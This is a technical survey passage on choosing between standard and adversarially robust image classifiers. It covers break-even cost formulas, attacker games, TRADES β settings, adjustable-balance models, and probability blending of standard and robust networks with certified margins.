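Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe a general way to find which models are worth keeping. They plot each classifier as a point and draw the convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary around the points. Only models on the boundary can be best for some combination of costs and frequencies, so the builder can discard the rest. They designed the method for the trade-off between detecting fraud and raising false alarms, but the same geometry applies to accuracy and robustness. They also suggest keeping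 all the models on the boundary so that the operator can switch when conditions change. Samsinger and colleagues found the same pattern in an older group of robust CIFAR-10 models. The standard model was best when attacks made up less than about 10% of inputs, one robust model was best between 10% and 30%, another was best above 30%, and two others were never best.

The comparison should also include a standard model. If the network in the table had 95% clean accuracy and no robustness with standard training, moving to β = 3 would lose about 0.21 clean points per robust point gained. The builder should then choose the standard model when k is below 0.21, β = 3 when k is between 0.21 and 0.32, and ExGrad when k is above 0.32. Few applications would fall into the narrow middle range, so the builder's main decision in this example is whether to have robustness at all.

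Small differences between models can be unreliable. Ye and colleagues report a spread of ±1.84 points around the clean accuracy for β = 3, which is larger than its advantage over β = 6. The estimate of 5.2 points of clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained is also imprecise, because it divides by a gain of only 0.35 points, and the robust accuracy for β = 9 has a spread of ±0.16. A builder should measure the final candidates over several training runs before relying on a close result.

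### A simpler break-even formula and the cost of training

Raff and colleagues use a formula that doesn't require a measurement of robust accuracy. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If A is the standard model's accuracy and z is the clean accuracy lost, the expected costs per input are

$$C_{\text{standard}}=(1-p)\,c_o\,(1-A)+p\,c_a$$

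$$C_{\text{robust}}=\big[(1-p)\,c_o+p\,c_a\big](1-A+z)$$

When both kinds of error cost the same amount, c, these simplify to c(1 − A + Ap) and c(1 − A + z), which are equal when z = Ap. For example, if a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

To include training, let D be the extra cost of building the robust model, divided by the number of inputs it will process. Adding D to the robust model's cost and solving for c gives

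$$c=\frac{D}{Ap-z}$$

The robust model pays only if each error costs more than this. (The equation Raff and colleagues print for this case subtracts the cost of errors on attacked inputs instead of adding it, but their final result is correct.) Suppose the standard model is 95% accurate, the robust model costs an extra $50,000 and loses 2 points of accuracy, and 5% of inputs are attacks. Over 10 million inputs, the extra cost is half a cent each, and the robust model pays if an error costs more than about 18 cents. Over 100,000 inputs, an error would have to cost more than $18. If z is larger than A × p, the robust model loses money however much an error costs, as long as both kinds of error cost the same.

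Raff and colleagues' formula implies that the benefit of robustness is greatest when the standard model is most accurate, although they write that it is greatest when the standard model is least accurate. A more accurate model has more correct answers that an attacker can turn into errors, so a higher A increases A × p, and therefore how much accuracy the robust model can lose before the standard model becomes the better choice.

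Their assumptions about attacks favour the robust model. For the ResNet-18 pair, their formula puts the break-even point at 12% attacks instead of 22% because it ignores the 59% of attacked images that the robust model gets wrong. Leaving out the cost of training and comparing the robust model with a weak standard one also favour robustness.

Assuming very strong attackers also favours the robust model. AutoAttack defeats the standard ResNet-18 every time, but the realistic grey-box attacks that Raff and colleagues cite succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the standard ResNet-18 would classify about 64% of attacked images correctly. The robust model could improve on this by at most 20 points, because its accuracy is only 83.53% even without an attack. The break-even share would then be at least 37%.

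The main assumption that favours the standard model is that error costs are equal. Because k rises in proportion to the cost ratio, a large difference in costs, as in the loan example, can easily outweigh the effects of all the other assumptions.

### When the attack share is uncertain

A builder may be able to estimate the attack share only to within a factor of ten. This doesn't matter if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. If attacked and ordinary errors are equally bad, the standard ResNet-18 is better at attack shares of 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. But if attacked errors are 100 times as bad, the break-even point is 0.29%, in the middle of that range.

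| Attack share | Standard model's cost per 1,000 inputs | Robust model's cost per 1,000 inputs | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 77 | 182 | Standard |
| 0.3% | 347 | 342 | About equal |
| 3% | 3,046 | 1,937 | Robust |

Losses are in units of one ordinary mistake. At the lowest attack share, choosing the robust model adds about 105 units of loss compared with the standard model. At the highest, choosing the standard model adds about 1,109 compared with the robust one. If the three attack shares are equally likely, the average loss is about 1,160 for the standard model and 820 for the robust one.

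The robust model has the lower expected cost on average, even though the two models are almost tied at the middle estimate. Expected cost rises linearly with p, so the builder should use the mean of the plausible values, here 1.1%, rather than the most typical value. When an estimate could be ten times too low or ten times too high, the mean is well above the middle. This uncertainty therefore favours robustness, provided that attacks do enough harm for the range to include the break-even point. The same reasoning applies to the cost ratio, since a tenfold error in it also changes k tenfold. Auditing a random sample of inputs can narrow the range for p.

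Plotting the costs makes it easier to compare several models. *Elaboration on Two Points* describes cost curves, which combine the unknown costs and frequencies into one horizontal axis and show each classifier's expected cost as a straight line. The model with the lowest line at a given point is the best one there, and confidence intervals show where its advantage is statistically reliable. Drummond and Holte devised the method for classifiers in general. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares cost curves with decision curve analysis, which was designed for clinical prediction models, where the frequency of a disease and the cost of missing it can be similarly uncertain.

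### Attackers who respond to the defence

The calculations so far treat the attack share as a fact about the world, like the weather. In reality, attackers may attack more often when they expect to succeed. Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender chooses a model and the attacker decides whether to attack. An attack is worthwhile if its success rate exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of an attempt}+\text{penalty for failure}}{\text{gain from success}+\text{penalty for failure}}$$

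When attempts take few resources and failures go unpunished, this fraction is close to zero. A rational attacker then attacks every input they control, even if the model is fairly robust. The attack share is therefore the same for both models, and the builder should use the largest share of inputs that attackers could control. Samsinger and colleagues think this share may often be as low as 1%, so with equal costs a defender may prefer the standard model even though the attacker attacks every input they can.

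Robustness can deter attackers when attempts are expensive. Suppose an attempt costs 70% of the gain from success, and failure has no penalty. Attacks on the standard ResNet-18 always succeed, so they are profitable. Attacks on the robust one succeed 59% of the time, so they lose money on average and a rational attacker stops. The robust model then processes only unaltered inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, it is the better choice when attackers would otherwise have altered more than about 12% of inputs. If attackers continued despite the losses, that threshold would be 22%.

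The builder should estimate a separate attack share for each model and use it in that model's expected cost. Otherwise, an operator who sees no attacks on a robust model might think the defence is unnecessary and switch to a standard model, which would make attacks profitable again. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise their choices, but Samsinger and colleagues doubt that it matters in practice, because a small change by either side upsets it.

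Attackers can also change how they attack. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and a defender who weighs detecting attacks against raising false alarms. Such an attacker may accept a less profitable attack that is harder to notice. These games show how rational attackers would behave under stated assumptions, but include no data on real attackers. They support Raff and colleagues' advice to make attacks riskier and more expensive.

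### Expected cost and planning for the worst case

Planning for the worst case means choosing the model that does best under the most harmful conditions the builder considers possible. If the share of attacks could be anything, the worst case is usually that every input is an attack. The builder would then choose the most robust model, regardless of its clean accuracy. Among the three TRADES models, that is the one with β = 9, which loses 1.81 points of clean accuracy to gain 0.35 points of robust accuracy. This trade makes sense only for a system whose inputs come almost entirely from attackers.

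Planning for the worst case is more reasonable when the attack share has an upper limit. Suppose again that an attacked error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. The builder thinks there is a 99% chance that the attack share is 0.03% and a 1% chance that it is 3%. The mean is about 0.06%, well below the break-even point of 0.29%, so expected cost favours the standard ResNet-18. Planning for the worst case favours the robust one, because it assumes the share is 3%. A large company that can absorb an occasional bad year should normally use expected cost. A small company that a wave of fraud would bankrupt has good reason to choose the robust model, just as it would have good reason to buy insurance.

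Robust accuracy also assumes the worst case, since it counts an input as a failure if even one change within the attack radius causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, which allows the model to fail on a small fraction of the possible changes. For some classes of problem, a model can meet this requirement with almost no loss of clean accuracy, however small the permitted fraction. Probabilistic robustness is a sensible target for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it gives much less protection against an attacker, who can search for the changes that make the model fail.

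### Minimum accuracies for severe harms

Minimising expected cost can lead to choosing a model that allows a few disasters because it prevents many trivial mistakes. If the builder can't put a credible figure on a harm, such as a death, it may be better to set minimum accuracies first, discard every model that misses one, and choose the best of the rest by cost, speed or another measure. Provost and Fawcett describe a classic version, the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which sets a maximum rate of false alarms and selects the classifier that detects the most cases within that limit. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) applies the idea during training by looking for the most robust classifier among those that reach a required level of ordinary performance.

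In *ORBITAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) used such a rule to choose a compressed model for a brain-computer interface that recognises four kinds of imagined movement from electrical signals on the scalp. A smaller model uses less energy but may be less accurate or robust. They allowed the compressed model to lose at most 3 points of clean accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy compared with the full-sized model. They chose the smallest version that passed an initial test, then checked it and several others with stronger attacks.

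| Model | Reduction in size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, standard training | – | 57.39% | 21.27% |
| Selected by the rule | 13.24% | 55.32% | 22.22% |
| Most robust compressed version | 26.27% | 53.95% | 23.06% |
| Half-size version | 51.68% | 49.83% | 19.70% |

The rule is easy to explain and check, but its cutoff is abrupt. The most robust compressed version reduces the model's size twice as much as the selected one and is slightly more robust, yet its clean accuracy is 3.44 points below the full model's, just outside the tolerance. A limit of 3.5 points would have allowed that loss.

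The example also shows the danger of setting limits relative to an existing model. With four equally common classes, a program that always gave the same answer would be right 25% of the time, with or without an attack, and every model in the table has lower robust accuracy. For a severe harm, the minimum should come from what the application can tolerate, even if no available model reaches it and the builder has to add another safeguard or leave the decision to a person.

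A minimum accuracy also implies an exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy, which the builder can check. If the builder had only the three TRADES models to choose from, a minimum robust accuracy of 49.8% would require β = 9. Lowering the minimum to 49.5% would allow β = 6 and recover 1.81 points of clean accuracy. The higher minimum therefore gives up about 5.2 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. If an error on an attacked input were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, that trade would be worthwhile only if attacks made up about 5% of inputs or more.

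## Setting the balance inside a single model

The simplest way to get a chosen balance between clean accuracy and robustness is to train one model for it. Most adversarial training methods have a setting that controls this trade-off, which the builder fixes before training. A few designs let an operator change the setting while the model is in use.

### How TRADES sets the balance

The best-known setting of this kind is β, the weight on robustness in TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the errors that a model makes under attack. It gets some images wrong even without an attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the border between two classes that an attacker can push them across. TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

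$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The term without β is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The term with β penalises the largest shift in the model's prediction that a permitted change to the image can cause. This term doesn't use the correct label, so a builder can also apply it to unlabelled images. When β is close to zero, training produces an almost standard model. As β grows, training puts more weight on keeping predictions steady relative to getting them right, and in the extreme the model could minimise the loss by giving every input the same answer. β acts only during training, whereas an operator can later change the mixing weight in a blend of two models.

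Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, at a radius of about 8/255. The table shows seven of them. The last column is the clean accuracy lost divided by the robust accuracy gained, both relative to the row above.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
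| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.0 |

A builder whose exchange rate k is 0.7 should stop at β = 2, because gaining another point of robust accuracy would lower clean accuracy by almost a point. Raising β from 4 to 5 is worthwhile only if k is above 3. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is above 3 only when attacks make up more than three-quarters of inputs.

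These rates don't carry over to other networks or tasks. In Ye and colleagues' results, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.36 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by just 0.25 points while robust accuracy rose by 4.56. The robust accuracies in the table come from PGD, the repeated gradient attack used in adversarial training, and AutoAttack usually gives lower figures. The table shows the shape of the curve, but builders have to measure the rates on their own models.

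### What the training radius does

β determines how much attacked images count in training, while the training radius determines which changes the model has to withstand. A toy example by Zhang and colleagues shows why the radius matters so much. They divide a line into narrow stripes that belong alternately to two classes, each as wide as the attack radius. Every point is then within reach of the other class. A classifier that is perfect on clean points gets every attacked point wrong, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. But if the attacker could move a point by only a tenth of a stripe, the perfect classifier would still get about 80% of attacked points right. Training for too large a radius can therefore create a conflict that no value of β will remove.

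Results on photographs also suggest that training against stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy more. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training under each of the two usual limits on the attack. With the ℓ∞ limit, clean accuracy was 82.92% on CIFAR-10 and 46.32% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the ℓ2 limit, which is weaker as normally set, clean accuracy was 87.76% and 59.36%. The two limits differ in the shape of the permitted attack as well as its strength, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radius.

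It makes sense to take the radius from the threat model and then adjust the balance with β. A builder who trains at a smaller radius to recover clean accuracy prepares the model for a weaker attacker than the one they expect.

### The cost of each new balance

Each new value of β or the radius requires another training run, which takes roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary run. Trying ten settings therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as training one standard model.

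Repeated adversarial training is only a nuisance for a small network. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, trained a robust ResNet-18 in 260 minutes on one H100, a data-centre AI chip. Ten such runs would take less than two days. But if a network normally takes a week to train, and adversarial training takes about ten times as long, ten adversarial runs would occupy the same machine for about two years. Faster algorithms exist, though some lose performance.

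Training for longer also changes the balance, usually for the worse. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, compared each model's most robust saved version with its final one. Under plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the final version was 1.34 points more accurate on clean images but 4.97 points less accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.05 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.30 points of robust accuracy. The model had overfitted to the attacks on its training images. A builder therefore has to test the model against attacks on a separate set of images throughout training and keep the best version, which adds computation to every run.

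### Models with an adjustable balance

An adjustable model avoids the repeated training runs. In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) feed the balance to the network as a second input, a number λ between 0 and 1. For each training image, the program draws a value of λ, gives it to the network, and weights the clean loss by 1 − λ and the loss under attack by λ. The network learns to behave differently at each setting. Small additional networks inside it convert λ into a scale and a shift for the signals in each layer.

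The first version worked badly because of batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals in a network using their running mean and variance. These statistics differed greatly between models trained only on clean images and models trained even slightly on attacked ones. With one shared set, the network learned to handle attacked images, but changing λ had almost no effect. Keeping two sets of statistics, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values, solved the problem.

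On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a single model's accuracy then ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust. The model also worked at values of λ not used in training. The robust figures come from a seven-step PGD attack. Tests with 20 steps and two other gradient attacks showed a similar range, but all of these attacks are less demanding than AutoAttack.

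Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, wanted to avoid the additional networks. Their method, FLOAT, adds random noise to the weights instead:

$$\hat{\theta}=\theta+\lambda\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here θ is a layer's weights, η is noise with the same spread as those weights, and α, which is unrelated to the mixing weight, is a noise strength that the layer learns. During training, clean images pass through the original weights with λ = 0, and attacked images pass through the noisy weights with λ = 1. FLOAT also keeps separate normalisation statistics. After training, the operator can reduce the noise to get a balance between the two extremes.

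*Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor called SMART, which uses partly different weights for clean and attacked images in the later layers. The table shows the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD.

| Method | Set for clean accuracy | Set for robustness | Weights stored, relative to one ordinary network |
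|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained models | 94.81% / 0.84% | 87.43% / 55.72% | 2 |
| Once-for-all (2020) | 92.82% / 21.72% | 88.15% / 53.67% | 1.47 |
| FLOAT (2022) | 95.22% / 21.97% | 89.01% / 56.31% | 1 |
| SMART (2023) | 95.26% / 19.36% | 89.04% / 57.84% | 0.54 |

Once-for-all uses only about a quarter less memory than two separate models, and it is two percentage points less accurate on clean images than the standard model. The comparison may be slightly unfair to it, since its designers reported 93.1% to 93.7% accuracy on clean images from the same dataset. The FLOAT researchers trained it with a different set of λ values and found that its results depended heavily on this choice.

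FLOAT also has less delay than Once-for-all. Once-for-all adds only about 1.7% more arithmetic, but its additional layers have to run one after another. The FLOAT paper estimates that a layer could take up to 1.66 times as long in Once-for-all as in FLOAT. This figure comes from a formula for one type of chip, so it doesn't show how much slower a complete system would be. In the paper's measurements, Once-for-all took up to 1.43 times as long to train.

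FLOAT also has sparse variants, which set many weights to zero. Removing 90% of the weights individually lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points at the clean setting and robust accuracy by 0.8 points at the robust setting. This saves storage but doesn't make the model faster on ordinary hardware. Removing whole channels can make it faster, but this lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 3.5 points at the same settings. A third variant combines both methods, using half the channels and about a fifth of the weights, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 1.3.

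SMART's experiments suggest that clean and attacked images need much the same early processing. Clean accuracy at the robust setting was 43.20% when every layer had separate weights for the two kinds of image, 84.60% when they shared all the early layers, and 89.04% when they also shared some weights in the later layers.

FLOAT and SMART beat the separate standard model on both measures in the table, so nobody would choose that model if those figures held under stronger attacks. The figures need checking because both methods add random noise at the robust setting, and RobustBench generally excludes random defences. FLOAT still did better than plain adversarial training under a version of AutoAttack designed for random defences. SMART's published tests use only PGD and FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. Builders should repeat the strongest tests at every setting they plan to use.

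The setting applies to all inputs, so if an operator turns it down during a quiet period, the model's robust accuracy stays at about 20% until someone turns it up again. The adjustment is also not entirely smooth, because robustness drops sharply when the model switches to its clean statistics. An adjustable model may be most useful before deployment, when the builder can use it to compare balances without training a separate model for each, then train a fixed model for the best one.

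### How much recent training methods gain

Better training can also improve the balance itself. Wang and Liu found that attacks changed an adversarially trained model's raw outputs less on the images it still failed on than on those it classified correctly. In their view, training already makes the outputs too rigid on the images it fails on and leaves the border between classes in the wrong place. Their method, RPAT, encourages the outputs to change evenly between the clean image and the attacked one.

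Takahashi and colleagues train a small student network to match the outputs of two larger teacher networks, a standard one on clean images and a robust one on attacked images. Their joint version also trains the student to match some of both teachers' internal features. Liu and colleagues' method, PIAT, addresses overfitting by averaging the new weights with the earlier ones after each pass through the training data. The earlier weights get more influence as training continues.

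The table shows changes in percentage points and includes new results for Wang and colleagues' Robust Alignment method. PIAT's CIFAR-10 result uses an additional loss term.

| Method | Compared with | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT | Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.28 | +1.26 |
| RPAT | Consistency-AT, a stronger method | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | +3.20 | +1.24 |
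| Robust Alignment | Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.97 | +0.63 |
| Two teachers, joint version | One robust teacher | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.40 | +0.11 |
| Two teachers, joint version | One robust teacher | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.17 | −0.25 |
| PIAT | CFA, the most robust rival | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.84 | +0.40 |
| PIAT | Plain adversarial training | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | +0.79 | +5.48 |

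Most of these gains are small compared with the gap between standard and robust models. A ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training is about ten points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the standard one in Bunzel's reference table. RPAT recovers 0.28 points of that gap. Training with two teachers raises the student's clean accuracy to 84.02%, still nine points below the standard model, and increases training time by half. The gains also depend on the starting method. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to MART, another form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.49 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.33.

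A larger network often helps more than a new training method. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 under plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4.57 points and robust accuracy by 4.22. A builder with room for a larger model should probably try that first.

Claims of a "better balance" also depend on how researchers score it. Takahashi and colleagues use the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which gives more weight to the lower of the two. At their model's scores, a one-point gain in robust accuracy counts as much as a gain of about 2.6 points in clean accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, that weighting would suit a system in which 72% of inputs are attacks.

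This can reverse the ranking. B-MTARD, a two-teacher method from 2024, has the lowest harmonic mean under AutoAttack of the ten methods that Takahashi and colleagues compare on CIFAR-10. It has 89.52% clean and 45.12% robust accuracy, while their joint version has 84.02% and 51.89%. Choosing the joint version gives up 0.81 clean points for each robust point gained. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, B-MTARD is better unless attacks make up more than about 45% of inputs.

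### When one model is the right choice

A single fixed model suits a device with little memory, because it stores one set of weights and processes each input once. It is also easier to evaluate, because there is only one set of weights to test at one setting, and no detector or router for an attacker to fool. An adjustable model loses some of this advantage because it makes different mistakes at each setting, so each setting needs its own tests.

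The threat should also be fairly stable, because a fixed model needs frequent retraining if the attack share or the likely radius changes every few months. If the application needs the clean accuracy of the best standard models, no setting of β is likely to provide both that accuracy and useful robustness.

A builder who tests with a weak attack can choose the wrong β. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network with β = 1 and β = 6, which gave clean accuracies of 88.64% and 84.92%. Under an attack called L-BFGS, robust accuracy was 84.41% for β = 1 and 81.58% for β = 6, so the lower setting seemed better on both measures. Under PGD with 1,000 steps, robust accuracy was 48.90% for β = 1 and 56.43% for β = 6. A builder who had run only the L-BFGS test would have chosen the less robust model and greatly overestimated its protection.

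When two models are close in robustness, even a fairly strong attack can rank them wrongly. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the second version of Wang and colleagues' Robust Alignment is more accurate than the first under PGD (54.87% vs. 54.55%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (47.50% vs. 47.94%). It is also four points less accurate on clean images.

Average robust accuracy can hide classes that are much less robust than others. Liu and colleagues note that CFA adapts its training to each class for this reason. Suppose a model has ten equally common classes and a robust accuracy of 50%. It could be right on 55% of attacked inputs in each of nine classes and only 5% in the tenth. If the tenth class is malware, the model gives almost no protection in the class attackers are most likely to target. Losses in clean accuracy can be just as uneven. An average loss of two points could be a loss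 of 20 points in one class and none in the others. The builder should measure both accuracies for each class, and choose β based on the classes that attackers would target and those where ordinary mistakes do the most harm.

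## Blending the outputs of a standard and a robust model

A builder who has both a standard and a robust model can combine them without further training. Both models process every input, and the system takes a weighted average of their probabilities for each class. A single number sets the weighting, and an operator can change it at any time. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2024) showed in *Mixing classifiers to alleviate the accuracy-robustness trade-off* that such a blend can keep the robust model's protection on many inputs even if an attacker completely controls the standard model's answer.

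### Averaging the probabilities

For an input x, the blend gives class i the probability

$$P_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)$$

Here g is the standard model's probability for the class, h is the robust model's, and α is the mixing weight. The system answers with the class that has the highest P. At α = 0 it behaves like the standard model, and at α = 1 like the robust one.

A classifier calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging the two models' raw scores would be dangerous because they have no upper limit. Suppose the robust model's weight, α, is 0.6, the robust model gives the right class a score of 10, and an attacker pushes the standard model's score for a wrong class up to 100. The wrong class then gets 40 points from the standard model, and the right class gets only 6 from the robust one. If we average the probabilities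 instead, the standard model can add at most 1 − α to any class, however strong the attack, because a probability can't exceed 1.

This limit is also why α should be at least one half. At α = 0.4, an attacker who controls the standard model can add 0.6 to the blended probability of a wrong class, while the robust model can add at most 0.4 to that of the right class, even when it is certain. When α is one half or more, a sufficiently confident robust model can outweigh the standard one.

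Bai and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on CIFAR-10 and found that averaging probabilities gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. They also tried giving the standard model less weight where its output had a steep gradient, which suggests that a small change to the input could alter the answer. A constant weight worked better, probably because the gradient can be gentle at the input and steep a short distance away. Averaging probabilities with a constant weight also did best with a newer standard network and with ℓ2 attacks.

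In practice, the blended model outputs the logarithms of its probabilities. This doesn't change which class is highest, and it gives attack programs the raw scores they are built to take. Those programs convert scores into probabilities themselves, and converting twice can weaken the gradients and make the blend look more robust than it is.

### How confident the robust model has to be

Suppose the robust model answers y. Suppose also that its probability for y stays at least (1 − α)/α above its probability for every other class, whatever the attacker does within the attack radius. The blend then answers y throughout the radius too. To prove this, take any other class i and write the blend's lead for y over i on the attacked input:

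$$P_y-P_i=(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_i)+\alpha(h_y-h_i)$$

At worst, the attacker makes the standard model put probability 1 on i and 0 on y, so the first term is at least −(1 − α). The second term is at least α × (1 − α)/α = 1 − α. The sum therefore can't fall below zero, and a margin even slightly above the required one also rules out a tie.

| Mixing weight α | Most the standard model can add to a class | Confidence margin the robust model needs |
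|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

No better guarantee is possible without assuming something about the standard model. If the robust model's top class leads another class by less than the required margin, a standard model that gives that other class probability 1 will change the blend's prediction.

The guarantee protects the robust model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the blend gets a clean image right only because the standard model corrected the robust one, no guarantee stops an attacker from reversing the correction. The clean accuracy that blending adds to the robust model is therefore mostly unprotected.

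### An attacked input and a clean one

Suppose α is 0.6 and an attacker has altered a picture of a horse. The standard model gives deer a probability of 1, while the robust model gives horse 0.85 and deer 0.05.

- Horse: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51
- Deer: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43

The blend predicts horse because the robust model's margin of 0.80 is above the required 0.67. If the attack had reduced that model's probabilities to 0.75 for horse and 0.15 for deer, a margin of 0.60, the blend would have assigned 0.45 to horse and 0.49 to deer. It would have wrongly predicted deer even though the robust model alone would have been right.

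Suppose the robust model misclassifies an unaltered picture of another horse, giving 0.45 to deer and 0.35 to horse. The standard model gives 0.97 to horse and 0.01 to deer.

- Horse: 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.60
- Deer: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27

The blend answers horse again, this time because the robust model was wrong but hesitant.

### The margins that robust models have in practice

Blending works well only if the robust model has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean inputs. Bai and colleagues measured this on the two ResNet-18 networks from the earlier calculations. The table shows the robust model's average confidence margins.

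| CIFAR-10 images | When the robust model is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Attacked with AutoAttack | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust model's median margin is 0.933 when it is right under attack and 0.378 when it is wrong on clean images, a wider gap than the averages show. The standard model's average margin is 0.982 when it is right on clean images and 0.986 when AutoAttack has fooled it, so its confidence is almost no help in detecting an attack.

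These figures help in choosing α. The blend protects a correct answer with margin m when α is at least 1/(1 + m), so a margin of 0.933 needs an α of only about 0.52. At α = 0.8, the blend protects correct answers with margins as low as 0.25, but the standard model can no longer correct most of the robust model's clean mistakes because their margins are larger than 0.25. An α between 0.52 and 0.8 leaves a few of the less confident answers unprotected under attack but lets the standard model correct more mistakes.

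The margins were measured using particular attacks, so they are estimates and don't prove that the margin holds everywhere within the radius. But they fit the results Bai and colleagues got when they varied α. Around α = 0.5, accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole blend rose quickly from almost zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the robust model's own figure. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell much more slowly than robust accuracy had risen. When α was above 0.55, attacks aimed at only one of the two models did less damage than attacks on the whole blend. This suggests that the attacks on the whole blend were reasonably strong, since weak ones would probably have done less damage than the simpler attacks.

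### Comparison with TRADES, and changing α in use

A fair test of blending is whether it beats a single model trained for the same balance between accuracy and robustness. Bai and colleagues took four TRADES models that shared an architecture but had different values of β, from 0 (standard training) to 6, and blended the models with β = 0 and β = 6. At each end of the range, the blend is just one of these two models, so it matches TRADES. Between the ends, the blend had clearly higher robust accuracy than TRADES under a 20-step PGD attack at the same clean accuracy.

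The blend also matched IAAT, a training method that adapts the attack radius to each training image and reached 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy. IAAT produces one fixed balance, while the blend could be adjusted further, to about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy. That adjustment gains about 0.9 clean points for each robust point lost, so it is worthwhile if the builder's exchange rate k is below about 0.9.

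Changing the balance between accuracy and robustness in a blend takes only a new α, whereas TRADES needs a new training run. The builder can run a set of clean test images through both models once, save the probabilities, and calculate the clean accuracy for every value of α in seconds. Robust accuracy takes longer to measure because the best attack depends on α, so the tester has to attack the blend again at each value.

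An operator who expects more attacks can raise α, then lower it afterwards. The change applies to every input, as in a single adjustable model. A separate network can instead choose α for each input, but attackers can then target that network too. A minimum well above 0.5 is sensible, because robustness falls so steeply near 0.5 that a small adjustment could remove most of it.

### Blends with certified robustness

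If the robust model has certified robustness, the blend can have it too. One way to certify a model is to find a limit on how fast each of its probabilities can change as the input changes, called a Lipschitz constant, L. Bai and colleagues show that the blend keeps the robust model's answer y for any change no larger than

$$r=\min_{i\ne y}\frac{(h_y-h_i)-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{L_y+L_i}$$

The numerator is the margin on the unaltered input minus the margin the blend needs. The formula therefore gives the size of input change that could reduce the margin to the required level.

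Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and averages the results, provides such a limit. With a noise level of 0.5, L is about 1.6 for ℓ2 changes. If the robust model's margin is 0.95, this formula gives the robust model alone a certified radius of 0.95 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.30. Blending at α = 0.8 leaves a surplus of 0.70 and a radius of about 0.22.

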